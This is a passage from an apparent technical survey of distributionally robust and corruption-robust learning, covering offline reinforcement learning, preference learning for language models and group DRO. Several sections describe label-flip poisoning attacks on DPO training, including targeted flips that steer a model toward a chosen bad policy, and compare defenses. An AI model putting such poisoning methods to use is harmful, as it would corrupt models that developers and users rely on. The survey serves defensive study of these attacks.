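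Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poisons made by flipping labels in the easiest group are likely to have higher losses than genuine examples from any group. For this probability to reach 90%, the standard deviation of the model's predictions within each group must be below about 12% of the gap between the group averages. A rule that amplifies every example above some loss then can't amplify the minority without also amplifying the poisons. The theorem doesn't exclude a rule with two thresholds, which would discard the examples with the highest losses and amplify those with the next highest.

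### Discarding before amplifying

DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, uses such a rule. In each batch of training records, it discards the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 100, ε = 0.05 and a CVaR over the worst fifth, it drops five records and trains on the 19 with the highest losses among the remaining 95. In terms of sets, the learner makes an optimistic choice among all distributions obtained by deleting a fraction ε of the data, then takes the worst case over a ball around that choice.

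DORO was more accurate and more stable than DRO on the original COMPAS data, and Zhai and colleagues report similar improvements on large datasets of faces and online comments. The learner has to set ε at least as high as the true contamination rate. An attacker who knows ε can try to keep the losses of poisoned examples just below the cutoff, where DORO gives them extra weight.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same filter to a milder form of DRO, which is averse to uncertainty about the distribution but doesn't optimize for a single worst case. Its convergence result assumes that filtering eventually removes the destabilizing effect of the outliers. The CelebA experiments give reason to doubt this assumption when an adversary chooses the outliers.

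With loss defined as the negative of reward, the filter deletes the lowest of the ten logged rewards. If the worst-case step then deletes the highest, the result is the trimmed mean, which led to the right action in both cases. But this uses the step's whole budget on a possible forgery and leaves none for later shift. Without the worst-case step, the filter makes inflated rewards more harmful. In the case with nine rewards of 0.4 and a forged 1.0, it deletes a genuine 0.4 and raises the estimate from 0.46 to 0.467.

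The filter can also hide real dangers. On the delivery robot's towpath, one trip in ten ends in the canal. A filter with ε = 0.1 deletes exactly those trips, so the towpath appears to be worth 1.00, more than the bridge's 0.88. Reweighting the remaining records can't correct this, because none of them includes a trip that ended in the canal. The same problem can arise in a treatment log, where the records with the worst outcomes may be forged or may describe patients who really died.

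### A distance that leaves out the outliers

The Wasserstein ball does not need a radius of 5 if the distance ignores a few extreme records. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, define a distance that removes up to a fraction ε of the mass from each distribution, rescales the rest and measures how far it has to move. If 5% of the records have moved by 100 and ε is at least 5%, those records add nothing to the distance.

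Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, build an uncertainty set from a version of this distance. Without a further constraint, the worst-case distribution could place a fraction ε of its mass arbitrarily far away, so they also require each distribution in the set to have a bounded covariance around a rough but robust estimate of the mean.

Their guarantee limits how much worse the chosen model does on clean data than the best model. The excess loss is at most of order

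L(ρ + √(dε))

where L measures how fast the best model's loss changes as a record moves and d is the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.22 in one dimension and 1 in twenty. If the clean distribution has light tails, like a normal distribution, the term for twenty dimensions falls to about 0.24. In simple regression problems, by contrast, outliers can make the excess loss of ordinary Wasserstein DRO grow without limit.

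This theorem concerns the model's loss on the clean distribution, so ρ covers small changes to many training records rather than a later shift. The same set contains the deployment distribution if the shift is no larger than ρ and the new distribution satisfies the covariance condition. One set can therefore bound the loss under both poisoning and later shift without the enormous radius.

Nietert and colleagues argue that the earlier approach of filtering and then using a divergence ball does not protect against small changes to many records. They also object that its guarantee requires a condition on the losses of every candidate model, while theirs requires one only for the best model.

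### Robust averages inside the optimizer

Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any combined method. It should reduce to standard learning from contaminated data when there is no later shift, and to standard DRO when there are no outliers. Their method passes both because it centres the Wasserstein ball on the clean distribution, although the learner has only contaminated records. The method follows Blanchet and colleagues in separating contamination from later shift.

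The method works in four steps:

1. For a linear model with weights w and a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ, the worst case over a ball of radius ρ equals the average clean loss plus ρζ‖w‖. The penalty doesn't involve the data, so false records can't distort it. (Lasso and ridge regression, two standard methods with penalties on the weights, also have exact interpretations as DRO, according to Blanchet and colleagues.)
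2. A reformulation of the average loss separates the part that is linear in the features. The algorithm then needs the features only through a weighted average of the records' feature vectors, with a limit on the size of each weight.
3. A robust mean estimator calculates this average from the contaminated records. Its error is of order √ε and doesn't grow with the number of features.
4. The algorithm updates w from the estimate, and then updates the weight of each record from that record and w alone. A false record may get a wrong weight, but it can affect the other weights only through w, and the estimator limits that effect.

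With a sample size of order d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, the resulting model's worst-case loss is within order σζ√ε‖w*‖ of the best possible. Here σ is the largest standard deviation of the features in any direction, and w* is the best set of weights. For d = 100 features and ε = 5% corruption, d/ε is 2,000 and √ε is about 0.22. More data doesn't remove the error of order √ε.

In the single-measurement example, this method would let the learner choose ρ based only on the expected shift. If that shift is 0.2, the penalty is small enough to keep the slope at 1, provided the estimator is robust to the altered records. A plain Wasserstein ball would need a radius of 5.2, which would set the slope to zero.

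The theorem covers absolute error, the Huber loss, logistic regression and the hinge loss used in support vector machines. It doesn't cover squared error, because any loss that grows faster than linearly has an infinite worst case in this kind of ball. It doesn't cover neural networks either. The algorithm also takes ε, σ and the distance from its starting point to the solution as inputs.

Li and colleagues object that DORO's guarantees apply to the exact minimizer of its objective, and that nobody has shown its algorithm comes close to that minimizer. They add that the guarantees rest on unusual assumptions and don't give the standard results when there is no shift. A related problem appears in the example of the ten rewards, where the filter alone made the inflated reward more harmful.

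They object that the outlier-robust Wasserstein set's guarantee gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, and that for some versions of the distance the set can't express the estimation of a mean. They also prove that the set turns into a variant of CVaR as ρ goes to zero, so it would emphasize outliers even without any shift.

Nietert and colleagues already gave a partial answer in their 2023 paper, showing that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable for general losses but weakens when the loss depends on only a few combinations of the features. Their bound still holds at ρ = 0, where it is of order L√(dε). The bound relies on the covariance condition, which Li and colleagues omit from their problem statement, so the CVaR objection applies most clearly to the set without that condition.

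| Method | Treatment of false records | Treatment of later shift | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farokhi | Larger Wasserstein radius | Could use the same radius | A few extreme records require a huge radius |
| Zhai and colleagues | Discards the highest losses | Divergence ball around the rest | No error bound for the algorithm |
| Nietert and colleagues | Distance ignores a fraction ε | Wasserstein radius | Error grows with dimension |
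| Li and colleagues | Robust average of the features | Penalty on the weights | Linear models with convex losses of limited slope |

### From predictions to policies

A clinic that makes one decision per patient could use Li and colleagues' method to predict each treatment's reward with a linear model. Even then, a low average error isn't enough to choose treatments well, because the model may be accurate for most patients and wrong for the few whose best treatment differs from most patients'.

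When a task has many steps, errors carry over from one value estimate to the next, because each regression's labels include the values from the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 in every round can add up to an error of 10. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires no assumptions about the labels, but a regression that fits wrong labels well still gives wrong values.

The other obstacle is that a new policy changes which states the agent visits. The combined guarantees concern the average loss over the clean distribution or distributions near it, but the errors may be concentrated in the states the new policy visits. Part of the shift therefore depends on the policy, so choosing a radius for that part requires first specifying which policies the learner will consider.

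Filtering by loss also becomes riskier. In a navigation task with rare rewards, successes may make up less than a fraction ε of the records. Discarding the records that fit worst could then remove every success, much as EPIc removed blond men. Early in training, the value estimates are wrong almost everywhere, so a large error is weak evidence that a record is false.

The penalty ρζ‖w‖ has a simple counterpart in reinforcement learning, the lower discount factor that results from Wang and Zou's contamination set. Forged records can't affect that adjustment, so a learner could combine it with a regression that tolerates false records. But a lower discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted, which might be of little use to a hospital that expects older patients.

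## Preference data for language models

A language model can be treated as a contextual bandit policy, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action. The logs contain no numerical reward for a good answer, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each record holds a prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. Learning from these records involves both problems from the last section. Users may later send different prompts or want different things, and some recorded preferences may be false.

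### From comparisons to a policy

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r and people choose y⁺ over y⁻ with probability

σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. The first fits a reward model that makes people's recorded choices between responses as probable as possible. A reward difference of 2.2 means that nine people in ten choose the better response. The second stage trains the language model to produce responses that get a high reward under the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model before this training.

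Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It defines a margin for each pair,

M = β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]

and minimizes the average of −log σ(M). Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and β controls how strongly the policy is tied to it. The margin is zero if the policy favours y⁺ over y⁻ exactly as much as the reference policy does. Both the reward model and DPO are therefore forms of logistic regression, in which a pair has a high loss when the model disagrees with its label.

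### A ball around the pairs and a ball around the prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, put a total variation ball of radius ρ around the training data in both stages of RLHF. In the reward stage, the ball surrounds the distribution of whole records, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n pairs at random.
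2. Calculate the loss of each pair under the current reward model.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible, within a total variation distance of ρ from equal weights.
4. Update the reward model with the weighted gradient.

The worst-case weights move a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 64 pairs with ρ = 0.1, that pair's share rises from 1.6% to 11.6%, and about six of the lowest-loss pairs drop out.

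In the policy stage, the ball is around the distribution of prompts. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and training gives more weight to the prompts where the reward minus the penalty is lowest. The reweighting matters only because a language model has to compromise between prompts, like the clinic that had to give all its patients the same treatment. Mandal and colleagues also apply the reweighted step to DPO.

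For reward models that are linear in known features, they prove that about 1/η² steps, with batches of about 1/η² pairs, bring the worst-case loss within order η of the best possible. This result seems doubtful for very rare pairs, because the worst case can put a share ρ of the weight on a pair that occurs once in a billion records, and batches of that size will almost never contain it.

The experiments used Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have 2 and 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on a collection of preferences called Unified-Feedback and tested on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT Bench, a set of conversations. Robust training made the reward models more accurate on average, and markedly so on reasoning tasks. The robust versions of policy training and DPO also did better on the unfamiliar data. The theory doesn't directly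 explain these gains, because the uncertainty set only covers changes in how much each training pair counts. It doesn't include new kinds of prompts, however large its radius.

### Wasserstein, KL and three separate radii

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two robust versions of DPO, each using a single ball around the whole preference distribution as its uncertainty set. WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball, which the algorithm approximates by penalizing the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the input. KLDPO uses a KL ball and gives more weight to pairs with above-average losses.

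*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) replaces the single ball with a set that has three radii. They limit how much the mix of user groups can change, how far each prompt's numerical representation can move, and how often a preference label can be reversed. *Factored DRO* similarly uses separate balls for contexts and rewards.

The label part has a simple solution. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, which raises the loss by exactly M. If the set allows a reversal with probability up to ρ, the worst-case loss is

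−log σ(M) + ρ · max(M, 0)

Ordinary DPO can always lower the loss of a pair by increasing its margin. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1 and 1.4 for ρ = 0.2. When ρ is one half or more, the best margin is zero, so the learner keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for the two responses and learns nothing from the pair.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on an artificial benchmark made from short social-media texts. A model continued the first few words of a text, and a reward function that mostly favoured fear over anger determined which of two continuations was better. At test time they changed the mix of groups, replaced a word in the prompt with a synonym, or changed the reward function to mostly favour anger. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that a model with half a billion parameters ranked correctly.

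| Method | No change | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, prompt radius only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, label radius only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

TPO has the highest average accuracy in every column, and Jian and Yang report the same for a model with one billion parameters. When the preferences changed, the label radius on its own added only 0.4 points to DPO's score, while the prompt radius added 2.1, which isn't what their names suggest. The label set treats every pair alike, but a switch from fear to anger reverses only some pairs. The change was also fairly mild, since ordinary DPO lost only four points. WDPO lost its advantage on the larger model, where it scored below ordinary DPO in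 all five settings.

### Weights within a response

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the worst case to parts of a response. They start from Reinforced Token Optimization, which uses a model trained with DPO to assign each token (a word or part of a word) a reward. Their version, DRTO, splits each response into up to eight spans at points where the model gave the next token a probability below 5%. It then calculates the average loss of each span and considers the worst reweighting of the spans in a batch.

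The uncertainty set is either a KL ball or a χ² ball. The χ² version again amounts to penalizing the standard deviation of the loss. Training took 16% to 17% longer than with the original method.

Compared with the original method, DRTO gained up to 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. The coding results, from an 8-billion-parameter model, are less clear. On LiveCodeBench, the KL version raised the score from 37.8% to 40.5%, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning also reached 40.5%. On MBPP, the KL version scored 70.2%, compared with 60.6% for the original method and 69.4% for supervised fine-tuning. On HumanEval, the χ² version gained 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164, and the KL version lost 2.4 points.

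The uncertainty set in Jin and colleagues' DRTO contains reweightings of text that the model has just written, so it does not cover new prompts or incorrect preference labels. If some labels were reversed, the DPO model would learn from them and pass the error on through its token rewards. DRTO would then reweight spans by an incorrect loss.

### One flipped pair in ten

Suppose a batch has ten pairs, one of which has a reversed label, and the model gives the true order a probability of 0.9 in every pair. The nine correctly labeled pairs each have a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.105. The mislabeled pair has a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.303.

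A learner that weights pairs in proportion to exp(loss), as the worst case in a KL ball does, gives each correct pair a weight of 1/0.9 and the flipped pair a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The nine correct pairs also add up to 10, so the flipped pair's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 50%. If the weights are proportional to exp(−loss) instead, the correct pairs add up to 8.1 and the flipped pair has a weight of 0.1, so its share falls to about 1.2%.

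Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a way to make DPO "distributionally robust", uses the second kind of weight. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write its objective as

−b · log(average of exp(−loss/b))

where b is a temperature. This is the smallest value, over all reweightings of the pairs, of the average loss plus b times the KL divergence from equal weights. The learner therefore assumes the most favourable reweighting instead of the worst one. A true worst case would be b · log(average of exp(loss/b)).

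The difference is in the sign. According to Yang and colleagues, the original objective applies the exponential formula to the log-likelihood, which is high when the model fits a pair well, but the worst-case formula needs a quantity that is high when the model fits badly. Dr. DPO therefore belongs with the optimistic repairs for contaminated data, not with worst-case methods, and offers no protection against later shift. In Jian and Yang's shift tests, its average accuracy was below ordinary DPO's in every setting and with both models.

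The batch calculation covers only one step, with the model's estimate held fixed. Suppose now that all ten records compare the same two responses and that the clean labels would all have favoured the first. The next table gives the probability that each method assigns to the true order at the end of training, with b = 1 for the exponential weights. The noise correction, by Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the expected effect of random flips, assumed here to occur at a rate of 10%. The last method discards the pair that fits worst.

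| Method | One of ten flipped | Six of ten flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| KL worst case, weights exp(loss) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| TPO's label set, ρ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Dr. DPO, weights exp(−loss) | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| Noise correction | approaches 1 | 0.38 |
| Discard one pair | approaches 1 | 0.33 |

With one flip, the worst-case methods move away from the truth and the optimistic ones move towards it. With six flips, no method can recover the true order, because the labels would look the same if the second response were better and somebody had flipped the other four. But the methods differ in how confident they become in the false order. The worst-case methods pull the policy back towards the reference, where the probability is one half, whether the flipped labels are the minority or the majority. Dr. DPO strengthens the preference that most of the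 labels support.

The first column also shows a drawback of trimming. If nobody flipped a label and one person in ten really does prefer the second response, the right probability is 0.90, since the Bradley–Terry model allows for such disagreement. Only ordinary DPO gives that value. Dr. DPO, the noise correction and trimming would all erase the minority's view. The same could happen to a rare but correct preference, such as a specialist's judgement that a fluent medical answer is wrong.

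### Flips chosen for their effect

Yang and colleagues studied attackers who choose which labels to flip. They assume a log-linear policy, in which a response's score is a linear function of fixed features. Throughout training, flipping a pair's label then changes the gradient of the loss by β times the difference between the two responses' features. The learner can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels were flipped.

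Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose flips would have the largest impact, where K is an upper bound on the number of flips. These are the pairs with the most dissimilar responses, and Trim-K removes them whether or not their labels are right. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them lower weights. In the main experiment, the pair with the largest impact had a weight of about 0.09, and the weights rose towards 1 at rank K. Both versions can be combined with a penalty on the squared distance from the reference policy's parameters.

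The experiment used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit. It represented each response with 384 features from a small text encoder and didn't train a language model. The attackers flipped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs at random, by largest impact, or to steer training towards a particular bad policy. The scores below are KL divergences from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, so lower is better. They measure closeness to that policy, not response quality.

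| Method | No flips | Random flips | Largest impact | Steered to a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
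| Trim-K with distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft trimming with distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Under the targeted attack, Dr. DPO and the noise correction did far worse than no defence at all. This fits the case with six flips in ten, since an attacker who concentrates on certain comparisons can make most of the labels on them false. The noise correction assumes that flips are random, and when they were, it did best by a wide margin. Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO even with random flips.

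WDPO and KLDPO scored about 0.1 under every attack and with no attack. KLDPO's weights were extreme in these runs. The settings used would give the flipped pair in the batch of ten about 99% of the weight. Guarding this heavily against the possibility that any label is false keeps all the learner's margins small and its policy near the reference policy, so it learns little from any label, true or false.

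The parameter distances support the same conclusion. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean policy, with the reference policy at the midpoint. The target was 40.3 from the clean policy, so the reference policy was about 20.2 from it. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 from the clean policy and soft trimming with the penalty ended 21.5 from it, compared with 30.7 for ordinary DPO. By this measure, ignoring the preferences and keeping the reference policy would have been slightly better than using either trimming method.

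Trim-K worked very well against the attack on the pairs with the largest impact, because it removed exactly the flipped pairs. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and Trim-K gets the same score when it removes 48,000 pairs from a clean dataset. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Flipped pairs still made up about 25% of the remaining data, down from 30%, and the result was worse than with no trimming.

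Removing pairs with dissimilar responses also leaves the policy further from the clean policy than removing the same number at random. Yang and colleagues found this on both clean data and data with random flips, using the distance penalty in both cases. The policy learns the most from true comparisons between very different responses, although false ones can also have the largest impact.

### What the bound for Trim-K guarantees

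The theory limits how far the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data can be from the gradient on the full clean data. Write s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … for the impacts, N for the number of pairs and δ for the largest impact that remains after trimming. The difference is at most

(Kδ + s₁ + … + s_K)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first part of the bound covers the bias from discarding clean pairs, and the second covers flips that remain after trimming. Dividing the bound by the curvature of the training objective gives a limit on how far the policy's parameters can be, at any point in training, from those learned on clean data. This limit holds for every choice of up to K flips, including choices by an attacker who knows the defence. It requires that training stay in a bounded region, and it can be very loose if the curvature is small. The distance penalty increases the curvature but adds its own bias.

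The formula doesn't show that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can change the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is always less than the bound for Trim-K. If every pair has an impact of 1 and the attacker can flip a tenth of them, the bound is 0.1 without trimming and 0.31 with it. The true bias from trimming may be much smaller than its bound, as it was in the experiment where the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest impact. But that depends on the data, and Yang and colleagues note that their bounds can't be used to rank the methods.

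Smaller experiments with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets suggest that most of the improvement comes from the distance penalty. With 30% targeted flips, Trim-K alone did worse than ordinary DPO on all three datasets. Trim-K with the penalty did much better, but DPO with the same penalty was nearly as good. On the Reddit data, Trim-K with the penalty scored 0.039, DPO with the penalty scored 0.043, and ordinary DPO scored 0.110 (lower is better). With 5% flips, ordinary DPO was closer to the clean policy than any method with the penalty.

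The learner also has to choose K. In another test, the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, and the researchers chose the K that gave the policy closest to the clean policy, which a real learner wouldn't have. Trim-K without the penalty did best with no trimming (K = 0) in eight of the nine runs and with K at 2% of the data in the ninth.

In a preliminary test with a small neural network instead of a log-linear policy, Trim-K with the penalty scored 0.115, against 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. The bound does not apply to such a network, because the impact of a flip changes during training.

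### Poisoning rates from 10% to 40%

Jian and Yang also tested TPO against flipped labels, on the same social-media benchmark and with a one-billion-parameter language model. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the training pairs, either at random or by choosing the pairs with the clearest difference in reward. They used only one of the three radii, the label radius, and chose each method's settings on clean validation data.

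All the methods got worse as the share of flipped labels grew. The noise correction did best against random flips, while TPO generally beat ordinary DPO and was about as good as Dr. DPO. When the attacker chose the clearest pairs to flip, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high rates. The table for ten identical pairs shows the same pattern, with the optimistic methods doing better when there are few flips and the worst-case methods losing less when there are many.

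As with the corrupted offline logs, a common radius suits random flips better than flips chosen by an attacker. To contain the clean labels of pairs an attacker has flipped, the set would need a radius of 1 for those pairs, but the largest radius in the test was 0.2. TPO's success at high flip rates therefore can't come from a set that contains the clean distribution. Jian and Yang suggest that it comes from the limit on large margins, which keeps the model from becoming too confident in a false preference.

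The limit seems to do little harm on other tasks. On a public set of six general tests, models with up to 8 billion parameters did about as well after TPO as after DPO on most tasks, and better at following instructions. For the largest model, the instruction-following score rose from 75.4 to 79.6 with a label radius of 0.005, but only to 77.5 with a radius of 0.01. Most of these gains may therefore depend on careful tuning, and the best radii were far smaller than those a learner would need against heavy poisoning.

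### A robust reward model and a pessimistic policy

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for problems with many steps. Each record is a person's comparison of two whole trajectories, and an adversary may alter the label, the trajectories or both in up to a fraction ε of the records. Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, but their adversary inspects the dataset and replaces records, as in strong contamination. The environment is a linear Markov decision process with d features and H steps.

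Their method fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the reward parameters and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together make the recorded choices most probable. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that are most probable under the current model and refitting the model to them. This works only if the trajectories are genuine, so the algorithm filters out comparisons with outlying features before fitting.

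When coverage is incomplete, the learner builds a confidence set of plausible reward functions around the estimate and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. It evaluates policies by calling an offline algorithm that tolerates false records, such as the robust value iteration of Zhang and colleagues. The next table gives the remaining loss and the number of calls, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

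| Coverage of the data | Remaining loss | Calls to the offline algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Full, measured by ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) · ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ | 1 |
| Weaker condition, measured by α | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ |
| Bounded coverage ratio ν | νκH²d^(3/2)√ε | 1/(εν) |

The exponent 1 − o(1) means that the loss is almost proportional to ε, but the difference matters in practice because the exact factor, ε · exp(√log(1/ε)), is about 0.086 when ε is 1%. The number of calls in the second row is also impractical, at about a hundred billion with ten features, one step and 1% corruption. The method in the third row needs far fewer because Mandal and colleagues designed a new offline algorithm that also returns the direction in which the worst-case value changes.

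The constant κ reflects a difficulty specific to preferences. Comparisons reveal the size of a reward difference only through how often people disagree, so the size is hard to estimate when they nearly always agree. If 90% of people prefer one trajectory, an error of one percentage point in that share changes the estimated reward difference by about 0.11. If 99% prefer it, the same error changes the estimate by about 1. A few false labels can therefore distort the estimates most where people's preferences are clearest.

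As in the two-arm log, choosing the highest worst-case value can be too cautious. Suppose the reference policy always gives response B, and the plausible reward functions put response A anywhere from 0.1 below B to 0.4 above it. A's worst case is a loss of 0.1 relative to the reference, so a pessimistic learner chooses B. A less cautious learner minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function. The largest regret is 0.4 for B and 0.1 for A, so this learner prefers A to B. Giving A 80% of the time and B the rest lowers the largest regret to 0.08.

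Regret also suits preference data because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the data just as probable. A worst-case reward therefore means little until the learner fixes a point of comparison, such as the reference policy, while regret is already a difference. But regret is computed over the same set of reward functions, so flipped labels that shift the whole set can also mislead a learner that minimizes regret. Suppose response A's true reward is 0.2 below B's, and flipped labels move the plausible range for A up by 0.4 from that value. Both the learner that uses worst-case reward and the one that uses regret would choose A and lose 0.2.

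## Mixtures of tasks and data sources

The worst case in the last section could put extra weight on any single preference pair or prompt. But training data often come in known groups, such as kinds of question, robot datasets, hospitals or game levels. A learner can restrict the uncertainty set to mixtures of these groups. This prepares the learner for changes in how common each group is, but not for changes within a group.

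### The worst mixture

Let L_b be the policy's average loss on group b, and q_b the group's share of the mixture. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, follows the rule

choose the policy to minimize the maximum, over all shares q, of Σ q_b L_b

The set has no radius, because the shares can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Jumping from one group to another would make training unstable, so algorithms usually change the shares gradually:

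new q_b = q_b · exp(ηL_b) / Σ over all groups c of q_c · exp(ηL_c)

The step size η controls how fast the shares change. After each update, the policy takes a gradient step on the loss weighted by the new shares. The next table shows the update for three groups of maths questions, with η = 1. For the last column, we assume that the losses stay the same.

| Group | Loss | Old share | exp(loss) | Share after one update | Share after ten updates |
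|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 33% | 1.22 | 24% | 0.2% |
| Algebra | 0.5 | 33% | 1.65 | 32% | 4.7% |
| Olympiad | 0.8 | 33% | 2.23 | 44% | 95.0% |

Normally the losses change, because the policy improves on the group with the most weight and the weight then moves elsewhere.

Group weights apply equally to every record in a group, whereas the weights in a KL ball can single out one record. A forged record among a thousand in its group therefore always has a thousandth of the group's weight. The danger arises when many of a group's records are false.

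### Groups that are simply hard

Suppose no amount of training can bring the model's loss on the olympiad problems below 0.8. Group DRO still gives these problems 95% of the weight, so the model hardly trains on algebra, where it could have improved.

The remedy is to subtract the lowest loss the model could achieve in each group. Suppose this lowest loss is 0.1 for both arithmetic and algebra and 0.8 for the olympiad problems. The excess losses are then 0.1 for arithmetic, 0.4 for algebra and 0 for the olympiad problems, and after ten updates algebra has 94% of the weight.

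A policy's excess is its regret, measured here against the best policy for each group. The rule from the last section that minimizes the largest regret is called minimax regret. In the next table, the second hospital treats a disease that few patients survive.

| Policy | Value at hospital 1 | Value at hospital 2 | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.02** |
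| Y | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.40 |

A learner that maximizes the worst-case value picks Y, whose value is 0.02 higher than X's at the second hospital and 0.40 lower at the first. A learner that minimizes the largest regret picks X.

### Several hospitals, one policy

*Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (2025) applies minimax regret to logged decisions from several sources, aiming for a personalized policy with low regret under any mixture of the sources. The method combines doubly robust estimates of a policy's value, like those for drifting rewards, with an online learning algorithm for the minimax problem. The paper proves that the policy's worst-case regret approaches the smallest achievable value as the total amount of data grows.

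A policy with low regret on each data source, such as each hospital, also has low regret under every mixture of those sources. The best value that any policy can reach on a mixture is a maximum of linear functions of the sources' shares, so it is convex in the shares. The chosen policy's value is linear in them. Regret is the difference between these two values, so it is also convex, and its maximum occurs when all the weight is on one source.

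Shi, Xiong and colleagues instead assumed that the differences between sources average out to the target environment. Minimax regret doesn't need this assumption, but it gives a dishonest source more influence. Suppose treatment A is better than B by 0.10 everywhere, but one hospital has forged its log so that B looks better by 0.15. If the policy gives B to a share p of patients, its apparent regret is 0.10p at the honest hospitals and 0.15(1 − p) at the dishonest one. Minimax regret picks p = 0.6, where the two are equal, so the learner gives most patients the worse treatment and loses an average of 0.06 per patient. Averaging over two honest hospitals and the dishonest one would have favoured A. Adding more honest hospitals makes the average more accurate but doesn't change the minimax choice.

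### Robot datasets

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, use group DRO to decide how much weight each dataset should get when a robot learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. The loss is high when the model gives the recorded actions a low probability. Unscrewing a bottle cap takes complicated rotations, so it may always have a higher loss than picking up a block, and plain group DRO could then ignore the simpler task. Re-Mix therefore uses the excess loss:

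1. Rescale the actions in each dataset to the same mean and standard deviation, and sort them into bins.
2. Train a reference model on all the data, and stop before it overfits any dataset.
3. Train a second model with group DRO, using its loss minus the reference model's loss.
4. Average the shares over this training run, and use them to train the final policy.

Early stopping matters because a reference model that has memorized a small dataset has almost no loss on it, so the excess loss is nearly the same as the plain loss.

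Hejna and colleagues tested the method on 11 robot datasets with 350,000 demonstrations in total. With the Re-Mix weights, policies did 38% better on average than with uniform sampling and 32% better than with weights chosen by experts. The gap was clearer when they kept only a quarter of the data, with success rates on four tasks of 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for the expert weights and 37.5% for uniform sampling. Each task had ten trials. On a single large dataset divided into 32 scenes, the weights made no notable difference unless they also removed data.

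The method needs a lot of compute because it trains two extra models. *ProMix* (2026) reports that the search takes twice as much compute as training the final policy, and that a search using less compute achieved a statistically comparable success rate.

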